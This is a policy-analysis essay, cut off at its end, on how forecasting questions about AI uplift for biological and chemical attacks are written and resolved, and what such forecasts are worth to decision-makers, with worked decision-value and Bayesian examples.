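# AI Uplift Questions That Resolve Only After a Biological or Chemical Attack: Their Value for Decisions

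## AI uplift and the questions written to forecast it

In discussions of AI and weapons, *uplift* means how much more likely an attacker is to succeed with AI than without it. The concern is that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) might help people with bad intentions and little training to carry out a biological or chemical attack. Such attacks have been very rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that there is so little terrorism because most people have no wish to do it, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will give the skill to people who want to carry out attacks but have so far lacked it.

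No AI-enabled biological attack on the scale Amodei fears has happened, so nobody can settle the disagreement by counting cases. That is one reason to turn to forecasting, in which many people put probabilities on precisely worded questions about the future. Writing such a question about uplift is hard, mostly because of what uplift is.

### Uplift is a difference between two success rates

In an invented example, 100 would-be attackers try without AI and 2 succeed. Another 100, alike in every other respect, try with AI and 6 succeed. The uplift can be described as 4 percentage points or as a tripling of the success rate. Both are correct, but the tripling sounds much worse, so it matters which one a writer means.

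Suppose that one attack succeeds in the real world, and the police find that the attacker consulted a chatbot at every stage. On the invented numbers, and assuming that AI never lowers anyone's chances, 4 of every 6 successful attackers with AI succeeded because of it, and the other 2 would have succeeded without it. An investigator cannot tell which group this attacker belongs to, because the same attacker never made the attempt without AI.

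Even the full two hundred attempts would be weak evidence. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as lopsided as 2 against 6 in more than a quarter of such experiments. An experimenter would need roughly 370 attempts in each group to detect a change from 2% to 6% by the usual statistical conventions (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect).

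A second complication is what "without AI" means. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the early evidence, takes the baseline to be what an attacker could already get from existing tools, above all the internet. Risk above that baseline is called *marginal risk*. One of the first experiments gave small groups of students without scientific training access to LLMs and looked at how far they got in planning an attack. It had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much of what the students learned they could have found with a search engine. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, then ran a similar experiment with 45 participants, randomly assigning some teams to use an LLM and the internet and others to use the internet only. The plans of the teams with an LLM did not score significantly higher. The models in that study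 are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the design is the right one for measuring uplift.

The definition also covers only the chance that an attempt succeeds, not how many people make one. In the invented example, an AI that triples the success rate while the number of attempts stays level triples the expected number of successful attacks. If it also doubles the number of attempts, the expected number rises sixfold. AI could also leave the number of attempts almost unchanged. Practitioners with long laboratory experience told Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), that people who want to do harm choose the tool most likely to work, which is rarely a biological one, and that AI makes the alternatives easier too. A count of attacks therefore depends on both the number of attempts and their success rate, and uplift covers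 only the success rate.

### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question has a wording, a deadline and *resolution criteria*, the written rules for settling it. Forecasters submit probabilities, and the platform publishes a combined figure, which changes as people revise their views. When the criteria are met or the deadline passes, whoever runs the question resolves it "yes" or "no". Nobody can check the forecasts against the outcome until then.

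The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform on which RAND collects forecasts from the public, opened *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) in February 2025, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Its criteria count an accidental release from a laboratory as well as a deliberate one, although the title would lead most readers to think of a weapon. The agent must be engineered and cause widespread disease, and anything that already exists in its current form outside a laboratory does not count. The question would therefore stay at "no" if an attacker used AI to obtain and spread a naturally occurring disease, however many people fell ill, but an accident at a laboratory that used no AI could resolve it to "yes".

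Under the same criteria, RAND's team will rely on broad scientific consensus and wants at least two declarations from the sources it lists, or else a credible admission from whoever engineered the agent. It will resolve the question "yes" if reputable sources find human bioengineering "highly likely" to be the cause. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) be used* is a companion question on whether a state will use such weapons in an armed conflict. It instead requires confirmation from at least two recognised international bodies or at least three reputable national intelligence agencies. These details can decide the answer, because an attack that nobody officially confirms would not resolve either question.

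Question writers need to define even the term "biological weapon". *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues for widening the Biological Weapons Convention to cover damage to infrastructure as well as to living things. A question that runs to 2030 and relies on the treaty's definition may therefore resolve on a different definition from the one its first forecasters had in mind.

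Questions about disasters can also resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. A forecaster who thinks the risk is small may therefore wait years for an outcome, and even then one quiet period is weak evidence that the judgement was sound. A question in the 2018 pandemic series on Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, concerned "a significant bioterror attack by 2025". Late in 2024 it was closed to new predictions and awaiting resolution, with a community forecast of 50% from 132 forecasters. How alarming that figure is depends on how the criteria define "significant". By then forecasters could no longer update it in response to news, and nobody could yet mark it right or wrong.

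### The ladder of possible criteria

Anyone writing a forecasting question about AI uplift has to choose what counts as a "yes". The options range from results a researcher can produce in an afternoon to an actual biological or chemical attack.

| Criterion | What settles it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model's exam score, or the marks that experts give to a written plan | All physical work |
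| Supervised laboratory trial | Whether people with AI complete laboratory tasks more often than people without it | Secrecy, obtaining materials, release, fear of arrest |
| Full-chain exercise with harmless stand-ins | Whether a team gets through every stage using substitutes that cannot hurt anyone | How a dangerous agent would behave, and whether anyone would want to go through with it |
| Real attack | People come to harm, and investigators establish the cause | The comparison with the same attacker without AI |

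A *proxy* is any measurable result short of a real attack, such as a test score or a trial outcome, that stands in for the attack. A question has an *end-to-end criterion* when only success along the whole chain, from intention to harm, will meet it. Peppin and colleagues describe the biological chain in general terms, with a malicious intention becoming an idea, the idea becoming data, the data becoming something living, and release as the last stage. They stress that access to information usually helps only near the beginning. In 2024 they knew of no empirical study that linked such access to the later stages.

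Another invented example shows why AI's effect on one step is a poor guide to its effect on the whole attack. An attacker without AI has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage, 10% through making the weapon and 40% through releasing it. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2%. One AI system raises the chance at the planning stage from 50% to 90% and does nothing else. A planning test would record a gain of 40 percentage points, but the attacker's overall chance would rise only from 2% to 3.6%. A second system raises only the chance at the making stage, from 10% to 30%. The planning test would show no change, but the overall chance would triple to 6%. Someone who had only the planning test would worry more about the first system, even though the second helps the attacker more.

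Questions already exist at several levels of the ladder, and their titles do not always show which. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* has traded at 64% for the end of 2026. "End-to-end" there describes a document, which a model could produce without anyone doing laboratory work, so this is a knowledge criterion, not an end-to-end one in the sense above. A second Manifold question, *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, comes closest to addressing uplift directly. It stood at 70% in September 2025 in very thin trading. It concerns people with a high-school education, and it can resolve "yes" if one of several bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, explicitly states that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts, or if an official study or exercise demonstrates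 the effect. Forecasters are thus partly predicting what an institution will be willing to publish. One Metaculus question went further in that direction and depended on whether OpenAI would itself flag a high risk under its own capability threshold.

Laboratory tests of uplift are more demanding, and there has been at least one serious attempt, a 2025 trial with novices. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, the trial's transcripts showed that the models frequently gave wrong advice.

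Researchers cannot deliberately run the full end-to-end test at the top of the ladder. No ethics committee could approve a trial in which success means that people fall ill, and volunteers cannot consent on behalf of the strangers a release would reach. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 also bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the later Chemical Weapons Convention ban developing and stockpiling them. An experiment would also need several hundred attacks, half of them by attackers without AI. The closest lawful test is a full-chain exercise with harmless stand-ins, which stops short of harm by design. For biological and chemical weapons, a full end-to-end criterion therefore requires a real incident. A question that uses such a criterion is an *attack-resolved question*, meaning that it can resolve "yes" only if a real attack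 or a human-caused outbreak occurs.

### An attack-resolved question on Metaculus

The standard example is *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?*, which a Metaculus user posted in February 2019 under the name SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050. It closes on 31 December 2029 and resolves the next day. The threshold in its title is 100 infections, not deaths, which is a small outbreak. In November 2025 the community forecast was 24% from 161 forecasters, compared with 25% from 160 a month before.

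The question is about synthetic biology, and neither its title nor its topic tags mention AI. It opened more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. AI is one of many influences on the answer, along with cheaper laboratory equipment, wars, and the choices of a handful of people. If the forecast rose from 24% to 30% next month, a reader could not tell whether the forecasters had changed their minds about AI or about something else.

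RAND's bioengineering question has the same deadline, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* listed its consensus forecast in late 2025 as 7%. That is less than a third of the Metaculus figure, though the two dangers sound much the same. Part of the gap must come from the criteria, since widespread disease is a far higher bar than a hundred infections, even though RAND's question also counts accidents. Part may come from different people forecasting on the two sites. How much each contributes is unknown, and unless a qualifying event happens first, there will be no outcome before 2030 to help separate them.

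Resolution criteria could require that the attacker used AI. A Metaculus question, for example, asked whether a major cyberattack that "uses LLMs in some important way" would occur before 30 September 2024, and it resolved "no". A similar question about biological attacks would be easy to write, but attackers can use AI without gaining any uplift, and as chatbots become an ordinary way to look things up, nearly every attacker will have used one. A question could instead require investigators to find that the attack would have failed without AI. This would at least address uplift, but investigators would have to judge what would have happened in an attempt that nobody made.

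A real attack is the outcome people care about, but by the time one resolves the question, the victims are already ill and it is too late for a government or an AI company to prevent it. Tests and trials resolve while there is still time to act, but it is less clear whether their results bear on attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, starts from the observation that companies' tests for dangerous biological abilities do not show how much the overall risk of an attack would rise if the results were bad.

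*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs reached several hypothetical abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent did not expect LLMs to match such a team until after 2030, but the researchers then ran the comparison and found that they already had. The study could check the forecast about the test, but the specialists' estimate of a fivefold rise in risk is still a judgement, and it would take actual epidemics to check it.

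## What a forecast is worth to someone who has to act

An official who must decide this year whether to require a safeguard cannot wait for epidemics to check the specialists' estimate. She will rely on some probability even if she does nothing. Better information helps her only if it leads her to a better decision, and decision analysts have had a way to measure that benefit since the early 1960s.

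### Decision value

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, defined the value of a piece of information as the increase in utility that a decision-maker gets by learning it and changing her choice of action accordingly. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person deciding, and in simple cases it is money. The calculation starts from the action that looks best on her present beliefs and the result she expects from it. She then goes through the answers she might receive. For each one she finds the action that would look best once she had heard it, and the result she would expect then. She averages those results, weighting each by the chance of hearing that answer, and subtracts the figure she started with. If *a* is an action, *z* an answer, *u* utility and E an expected value,

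decision value = average over *z* of [ best over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *z*) ] − best over *a* of E(*u* | *a*)

The value of an answer to someone who has to act is how well she can expect to do if she hears it before choosing, minus how well she can expect to do if she chooses without it. The difference is zero if the answer comes after she has acted, because she chooses without it either way. It is also zero if she would take the same action whatever the answer was.

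Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* explains the value of a forecast with a $500 suit and a 10% chance of rain heavy enough to ruin it. Going out without an umbrella costs $50 on average, so if an umbrella costs $20, the best choice without a forecast is to buy one. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy one only when rain was coming, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. It is worth nothing if it arrives after the shop has shut, or if umbrellas are free, because then he takes one every day anyway. Raiffa and Schlaifer published their definition of the value of information in 1961, five years before the article says Ronald Howard of Stanford invented the theory, and Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, traces the formal study back at least to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

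Decision value is never negative for someone who uses the information properly, since she can always ignore it. Xu proves this and also shows how misusing information can leave someone worse off than not having it. In one example, a driver sees a truck in the next lane brake, fails to consider that a hidden car may be cutting in ahead of it, and makes a dangerous lane change.

Some forecasting papers use "value of information" differently, to mean the expected drop in uncertainty about another question, often measured in bits. An answer can remove a lot of that uncertainty and still have no value for a decision.

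### Why attack-resolved questions look useless

The rule about late answers seems to dispose of any question that only a real attack can settle. The argument goes like this:

1. An attack-resolved question resolves "yes" only when an attack has happened.
2. Anything that prevents an attack has to be in place before it.
3. So the resolution cannot guide the prevention of that attack.
4. So the question is useless for prevention.

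The first three steps are sound, though step 3 covers only the attack that resolves the question. A resolution in 2028 could still help prevent an attack in 2030. Step 4 does not follow, because it confuses the resolution with the forecast. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes the crowd forecast as a series of probabilities running from a question's start date to its close date. In November 2025, four years before the question closes, any official could have read Metaculus's 24% forecast for a synthetic biological attack and acted on it without the resolution.

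A better argument for the same conclusion is that an official should act on a forecast only if she has some reason to trust it. The usual reason is a track record, meaning that things the forecasters called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time. Questions that almost never resolve "yes" add very little to that record. This objection has force, but it concerns the evidence of the forecasters' skill, which their forecasts on other questions can provide.

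A question that resolves only after an attack can be valuable in three ways. Its forecast probability may change a decision today. Its answer may change later decisions and help people learn whose forecasts to trust.

### The safeguard example

Suppose that the yearly risk of a major attack is either 0.3% or 1.5%, the two figures that the median biosecurity specialist gave for a world without and with certain LLM abilities, and that the official thinks each equally likely. The other numbers are invented. An attack costs 1,000 units of harm. A safeguard costs 8 units a year and brings a risk of 1.5% down to 0.3%, but does nothing if the risk is 0.3% already. Her expected yearly costs are:

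| | Risk is 0.3% | Risk is 1.5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Safeguard | 11 | 11 | 11 |

With no further information, she skips the safeguard, because her expected cost is 9 without it and 11 with it. If she knew the true risk at the start of the year, she would buy the safeguard only when the risk was 1.5%. Her expected cost would be 11 in that case and 3 in the other, an average of 7. A perfect early answer is therefore worth 2 units a year.

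Real indicators make mistakes. Suppose one raises an alarm 80% of the time when the risk is 1.5% (its hit rate) and 20% of the time when the risk is 0.3% (its false-alarm rate), and she buys the safeguard whenever it does. If the risk is high, her expected cost is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 15 = 11.8. If the risk is low, it is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.6. The average is 8.2, which is 0.8 lower than her expected cost without the indicator.

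Now suppose that she can learn about the risk only by waiting to see whether an attack happens. The chance of one this year is 0.9%, the average of the two possible risks. If it happens, the probability that the risk is 1.5% rises from 50% to 83%, because an attack is five times as likely under the higher risk. She then adopts the safeguard, which saves her a net 4 units a year if the risk is high and loses 8 if it is low, so she expects to gain 0.83 × 4 − 0.17 × 8, or about 2 units, in each later year. Since there is only a 0.9% chance of an attack, the answer is worth 0.018 units for each later year, less than a hundredth of what the perfect early answer is worth. A year without an attack lowers the probability of high risk only to 49.7%, so she continues without the safeguard.

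Waiting longer helps a little. If the question runs for five years, the chance of at least one attack is about 7.3% under the higher risk and 1.5% under the lower. The answer is then worth about 0.086 units for each year after that. A perfect answer at the start would have been worth 10 units over the same five years.

The standing probability does much better. The safeguard lowers the yearly risk to 0.3%, so it is worth buying when the risk without it is above 1.1%. Her own estimate is 0.9%. Suppose she trusts a group of forecasters and, before looking at their forecast, thinks it is equally likely to be 1.3% or 0.5%. If it is 1.3%, she buys the safeguard and expects to be 2 units a year better off. If it is 0.5%, she doesn't buy it, as she had already planned. Looking at the forecast is therefore worth an average of 1 unit a year to her, half as much as the perfect answer, and she doesn't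 have to wait for any question to resolve.

This works only if the forecast is about the risk that the safeguard would reduce. Suppose that a full percentage point of the 1.3% came from attackers who don't need AI. A safeguard on AI systems could then remove at most 0.3 points, saving at most 3 units at a cost of 8. Neither the Metaculus question nor RAND's bioengineering question separates those attackers from the rest. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, names two obstacles to the use of forecasts, which are that they may not be relevant to the decision and that decision-makers do not know what good forecasts cost. Raiffa and Schlaifer calculate the net gain from information by subtracting its cost. That cost may be modest, since according to the essay a Norwegian defence tournament with 240 questions took less than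 half of one researcher's annual work, mostly spent writing the questions.

Learning which forecasters to trust can also be worth something. Suppose a group of forecasters raises alarms, and the official thinks it equally likely that they are skilled, with the 80% and 20% rates above, or that they are guessing and raise an alarm half the time whatever the risk. Averaged over the two possibilities, their hit rate is 65% and their false-alarm rate is 35%. If she bought the safeguard whenever they raised an alarm, she would be 0.1 units a year worse off than if she ignored them, so she ignores them, even though they may be skilled. A track record that showed her whether they were skilled would gain her 0.8 units a year if they were and nothing if they weren't, so it is worth 0.4 units a year on average. Attack-resolved questions will hardly ever supply that record, and without a resolution forecasters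 can score such questions only by indirect methods.

### The break-even rule

The arithmetic for the indicator works for any pair of error rates. If the risk is high, a correct alarm saves the official a net 4 units. If the risk is low, a false alarm costs her 8. The two cases are equally likely, so acting on the alarms is worth

½ × hit rate × 4 − ½ × false-alarm rate × 8 = 2 × hit rate − 4 × false-alarm rate

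units a year. This is positive only if the hit rate is more than twice the false-alarm rate. The ratio of the two rates is the *likelihood ratio* of an alarm, which measures how many times more probable the alarm is when the risk is high than when it is low. At a ratio of 2 or less she does better to ignore the alarms, and the indicator's decision value is zero.

Even very good forecasters can fail this rule. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives rough figures for how well people in forecasting tournaments separate real signals from false ones. The best group are *superforecasters*, generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. When they are strict about raising an alarm, they catch 50% of real cases with a 16% false-alarm rate. With the example's numbers, that meets the rule and is worth 0.36 units a year. When they relax enough to catch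 84%, their false-alarm rate rises to 50% and they no longer meet it. An official who bought the safeguard on every alarm would then lose 0.32 units a year compared with ignoring them all. When they catch 99%, the false-alarm rate is 90% and the loss is larger.

Ordinary forecasters who catch 50% of cases have a 31% false-alarm rate, so they fail at the setting where superforecasters pass. They could pass by raising alarms much less often. Under the standard bell-curve model behind these figures, their forecasts would then be worth at most about 0.05 units a year, compared with 0.38 for superforecasters at their best setting.

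The same rule shows how a test or laboratory trial can have no value for a decision when its *proxy validity* is weak, meaning that the proxy is only loosely connected to the real risk of attack. Suppose a test result matches the real level of risk two times in three, whether that risk is high or low. The hit rate is then 67%, the false-alarm rate is 33%, and the decision value is exactly zero. Even if the researchers ran the test perfectly and published it years ahead of any attack, the official would still be right to go on as before.

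Lateness also reduces a forecast's value. If the perfect answer arrives halfway through the year, and costs and risks fall evenly over the months, it is worth 1 unit that year instead of 2. If the safeguard also takes six months to set up, the answer is worth nothing until the following year. *Lead time*, the time between an indicator resolving and the harm it warns of, therefore has to cover the time it takes to act, which can be long when acting means passing a law.

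### How far the result depends on the numbers

Raiffa and Schlaifer insist that the decision whether to gather information "must always depend critically on the prior distribution", meaning what the decision-maker believed beforehand. The example bears them out. When the official would otherwise do without the safeguard, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate has to be greater than

(chance that the risk is low × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (chance that the risk is high × net saving from a correct one)

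With even chances, an indicator is worth acting on only if its ratio of hits to false alarms exceeds 8 ÷ 4, or 2. If she thinks the higher risk is only 20% likely, the ratio must exceed 6.4 ÷ 0.8, or 8. The indicator with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a ratio of 4, so its value falls from 0.8 units a year to zero. The table gives decision values in units a year, and the last column applies to each year after the one in which she waits for an attack.

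| Chance that the risk is 1.5% | Yearly cost of safeguard | Best choice with no further information | Perfect early answer | Indicator with 80% hits, 20% false alarms | Answer only through an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | No safeguard | 2 | 0.8 | 0.018 |
| 20% | 8 | No safeguard | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | Safeguard | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | Safeguard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | No safeguard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
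| 50% | 13 | No safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An official who starts with a 20% probability that the risk is high would not buy the safeguard even after an attack, because the attack would raise that probability to only 56%, and at a cost of 8 she needs 67%. If she starts at 80%, she already has the safeguard in place and would use the indicator to learn when she can safely drop it. An attack would not change her estimate then, because with the safeguard running the chance of an attack is 0.3% whether the underlying risk is high or low.

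The official should keep a safeguard costing 2 units even after an all-clear from the indicator, while one costing 13 would not be worth buying even if she were certain of the higher risk. An imperfect indicator is most valuable when the decision is close, and has no value when her beliefs or the safeguard's price have already settled it. Two officials who start with different probabilities can therefore disagree about whether a test is worth running without either being mistaken.

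### Precaution without forecasts

All of these figures are based on an attack costing 1,000 units. If it costs 10,000, the safeguard saves 120 units a year when the risk is high, and it is worth buying whenever the probability of high risk is above about 7%. An official who starts at 50% will still be at 20% after an all-clear from the indicator. She buys the safeguard whatever the indicator shows, so the indicator has no value to her.

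Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, thinks that pandemics and wars are generally like this. In a statement to forecasters during the first months of COVID-19, Taleb (2020) argued that predicting a single number for such events violates common sense and probability theory, and that managing risk means attending to extremes rather than averages. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) made the case at length in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, using COVID-19 as the example. A quantity has *fat tails* when rare extreme cases make up much of the total, as happens when harm multiplies because each infected person infects others. They recommend strong precaution for risks of this kind. Taleb had been warning about pandemics since January 2020. In an interview that Acquisition Talk quoted in *Nassim Taleb says prepare for the worst-case in fat-tailed events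 like pandemics* (2020), he said his advice at the time was to worry about things that multiply, above all pandemics, and nothing else.

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability that harm exceeds some threshold *K* with the expected harm from all events above it. The expected harm has two parts. The first is *K* multiplied by the probability, which would be the total if every event only just crossed the threshold. The second adds up the probabilities of exceeding every higher level, and it can be far larger. For the 24% forecast of an attack that infects at least 100 people, the first part is 24 infections. In the standard model of fat tails, the second part equals the first divided by α − 1, where α is the *tail index* and a lower α means a fatter tail. The second part is therefore another 24 infections if α is 2, and 240 if α is 1.1. If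 α is 1 or below, the expected harm is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues put the tail index for pandemics well below 1.

In reality the size of the population limits the harm, so the expected harm is finite. But the worst cases account for most of it, and we can learn little about those from a forecast about 100 infections. If attacks become rarer and much worse, their probability can fall while the expected harm rises. In Taleb and colleagues' view, forecasting the probability well therefore gives no information about the expected harm. Their objection is strongest for contagious agents. Chemical attacks do not spread from person to person, so the case for treating them as a multiplying risk is much weaker.

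Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters, does not dispute that fat tails need different tools. He argues, with Lu and Mellers, that the two programmes do different jobs. Forecasters try to raise the number of true alarms for a given number of false ones, while policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. Someone who fears a catastrophe can reasonably accept a great many, but better forecasting would still give her fewer false alarms for the same protection.

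Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution rests on probabilities that its advocates leave unstated. Taleb and his co-authors reserve precaution for a narrow class of multiplying, systemic risks and dismiss "frivolous" ones. Tetlock and colleagues reply that telling serious risks from frivolous ones requires judging how likely each scenario is, and that without this judgement anyone who can invent a worst case could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. In a post collected on Taleb's site, Fooled by Randomness, Tetlock suggested that each side in such disputes should make short-term forecasts on the key issues and stake its credibility on them.

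The example supports Tetlock on this point. Even the decision to buy the safeguard against a loss of 10,000 units depends on a forecast, because the official's probability of high risk has to be above 7%. That threshold is easy to meet for one risk, but governments face many at once, and contingency plans that go beyond talk soon become expensive. An official with ten candidate threats and money for three has to rank them, which requires some idea of how likely each one is.

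Taleb and colleagues then wanted proof that better probabilities help decision-makers. They asked what anybody would do differently if forecasters refined the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. By the formula for decision value, the change matters only to people whose break-even point lies between those figures. An official with a break-even point of 16% would act at 17% but not at 15%, and would gain only one percentage point of the loss that her action prevents. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen a more favourable case. They asked what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act had he seen the briefers' track records. That change would alter the decision on every precaution with a break-even point between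 1% and 10%, and there were probably many of those.

It is uncertain whether forecasters can deliver such a change for rare events. The tournaments that superforecasters won used questions about outcomes that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains from selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they say that neither they nor their critics know how rare events must be before the gains disappear. Yearly risks of 0.3% and 1.5% are far below the tournament range, so the tournament hit rates and false-alarm rates probably overstate how accurate forecasts made directly about attacks would be. They are a better guide to forecasts about earlier, more common events that bear on the risk of an attack.

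## What an actual attack would show about AI uplift, and how soon

In the safeguard example, the official only had to learn from an attack whether the yearly risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. After a real attack, people would also want to know whether AI was the reason for it. An attack would be strong evidence about the size of the risk but much weaker evidence about AI's part in it. Investigators of past attacks have sometimes needed years just to identify who was responsible.

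### One attack against ten quiet years

The specialists in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gave both rates for 2028, and the higher one is conditional on LLMs having reached certain test results by early 2026. For this arithmetic, any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people counts as an attack.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For an attack that ratio is 5, so one attack raised the official's odds from 1 to 1 (50%) to 5 to 1 (83%).

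A year without an attack has a probability of 98.5% at the higher rate and 99.7% at the lower, so after *n* quiet years

odds on the higher rate = starting odds × (0.985 ÷ 0.997)ⁿ

The fraction in brackets is about 0.988. Ten years without an attack multiply the odds of the higher rate by about 0.89, which lowers a starting probability of 50% to 47%. One attack multiplies those odds by five. Offsetting it would take ln 5 ÷ ln(0.997 ÷ 0.985), or about 133, years without an attack.

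The lack of an attack so far is weak evidence against the specialists' higher rate for another reason. That rate applies only once LLMs have the abilities in question, and the first model known to match the virologists, OpenAI's o3, did so in April 2025. About a year and a half without an attack since then multiplies the odds that the higher rate is right by 0.98.

A quiet period is also weak evidence that safeguards work. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding virology lab task. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had defences against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. If AI does give people this ability, a government brings in both measures, and ten quiet years follow, those years would raise the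 odds that the measures work as well as the specialists expect, rather than not at all, by a factor of only 1.09.

Years without an event are much better evidence when that kind of event is more common. In the table, AI either makes no difference or multiplies the yearly risk by five. The first row has the specialists' figures, and the other two are invented.

| Yearly risk if AI makes no difference | Yearly risk if AI multiplies it by five | Effect of ten quiet years on the odds of the higher rate | Quiet years that count for as much as one attack |
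|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | × 0.89 | 133 |
| 2% | 10% | × 0.43 | 19 |
| 10% | 50% | × 0.003 | 3 |

Small chemical incidents, which harm a handful of people, may belong in one of the lower rows. If one happened about every ten years before AI, three years without one would be good evidence against a fivefold rise. That evidence would apply only to small chemical incidents, because causing an epidemic takes different skills. It would also depend on the police or doctors recognising every incident, which is doubtful for small ones.

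An attack is evidence that the rate is high rather than low, but it cannot by itself show why the rate is high. Cheaper laboratory equipment or a new extremist movement could also raise the risk to 1.5%. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the lower rate, 25% to a higher rate caused by AI and 25% to a higher rate caused by something else. After one attack, those probabilities become 17%, 42% and 42%. Both explanations for a higher rate are now more likely, but AI is still no more likely than the alternative.

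### Four findings that would credit an attack to AI

To choose between them, investigators would have to look into the attack itself. Four findings would be necessary before anyone could credit it to AI:

1. The event was deliberate, and not a natural outbreak or an accident.
2. A particular person or group was responsible.
3. Those people used AI to prepare it.
4. The attack would have failed without AI.

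Investigators have ordinary ways to establish the first three, such as samples, confessions and seized computers. Evidence of AI use may even turn up sooner, since chat services can keep records and police have recovered chatbot conversations after recent plots. But a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any company, and a careful attacker could wipe the machine.

The discovery that an attacker used AI also becomes less informative as AI use becomes more common. Suppose again that AI triples an attacker's chance of success, from 2% to 6%. If only 10% of would-be attackers use AI, 25% of the successful ones will have used it, compared with 10% if AI gave no uplift, so finding AI use in a successful attacker is 2.5 times as probable with uplift as without it. If 90% of would-be attackers use AI, the shares are 96% and 90%, and the ratio is only 1.07. Finding that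 a successful attacker had used no AI would then be more informative, because it would be nearly three times as probable if AI gave no uplift.

The claim that the attack would have failed without AI is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. Investigators cannot observe it, but they could still argue for it, much as a court decides whether a patient would have lived with proper treatment. The best evidence would be transcripts in which someone without training repeatedly got stuck, asked a chatbot for help, and succeeded by following its answers.

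Even that would leave room for doubt, because people with little training made or used biological weapons before chatbots existed. *my best 11,600-word guess*, a history of biological weapons posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a religious commune in Oregon that poisoned hundreds of people in 1984 with no more expertise than a nurse's. It also describes a Minnesota militia that followed public instructions and made enough of a toxin to kill more than 100 people before the police stopped it in 1995. If a similar group did the same today using a chatbot, the transcripts would look like proof of uplift. Training doesn't guarantee success either. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had its own laboratories, but its attempted biological attack in Tokyo in 1993 hurt nobody.

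Epidemiologists face the same problem when a smoker develops lung cancer, and they use the rates among smokers and non-smokers to calculate a *probability of causation*. If a cause multiplies the risk by *R* and never prevents a case, the probability that it was necessary in any one case is 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 5, that probability is 80%.

But to apply the formula to an attack, an investigator has to know *R* for AI, which is what people hoped to learn from the attack. Suppose nothing else has raised the rate, and one person starts with a 50% belief that AI has raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. After an attack, her belief rises to 83%, and multiplying that by the formula's 80% gives her a 67% chance that this attack needed AI. A colleague who starts at 10% ends with a 29% chance that it did. Both have read the same case file and made no mistakes, but they still disagree about whether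 AI was to blame, mostly because they disagreed beforehand.

A question could require all four findings before it resolves "yes". Suppose that, after an attack that depended on AI, investigators have a 90% chance of showing that it was deliberate, then a 70% chance of identifying the attacker, an 80% chance of finding the AI use and a 50% chance of being willing to say publicly that the attack would otherwise have failed. The chance of all four is about 25%, so the question would resolve "no" after about three in four AI-dependent attacks. A "yes" would be very strong evidence of uplift. But if AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, the question would have only a 0.3% chance of resolving "yes" each year, and it would take more than 500 years without a "yes" to cut the odds of uplift by a factor of five.

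### How long investigators have taken

Investigators have not established all four findings for any major biological or chemical attack, but older cases give some idea of how long it takes to show that people caused an event and to identify them.

| Event | People fell ill | Human cause established | Those responsible identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax release, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union | April 1979 | 1992, by official admission | 1992 |
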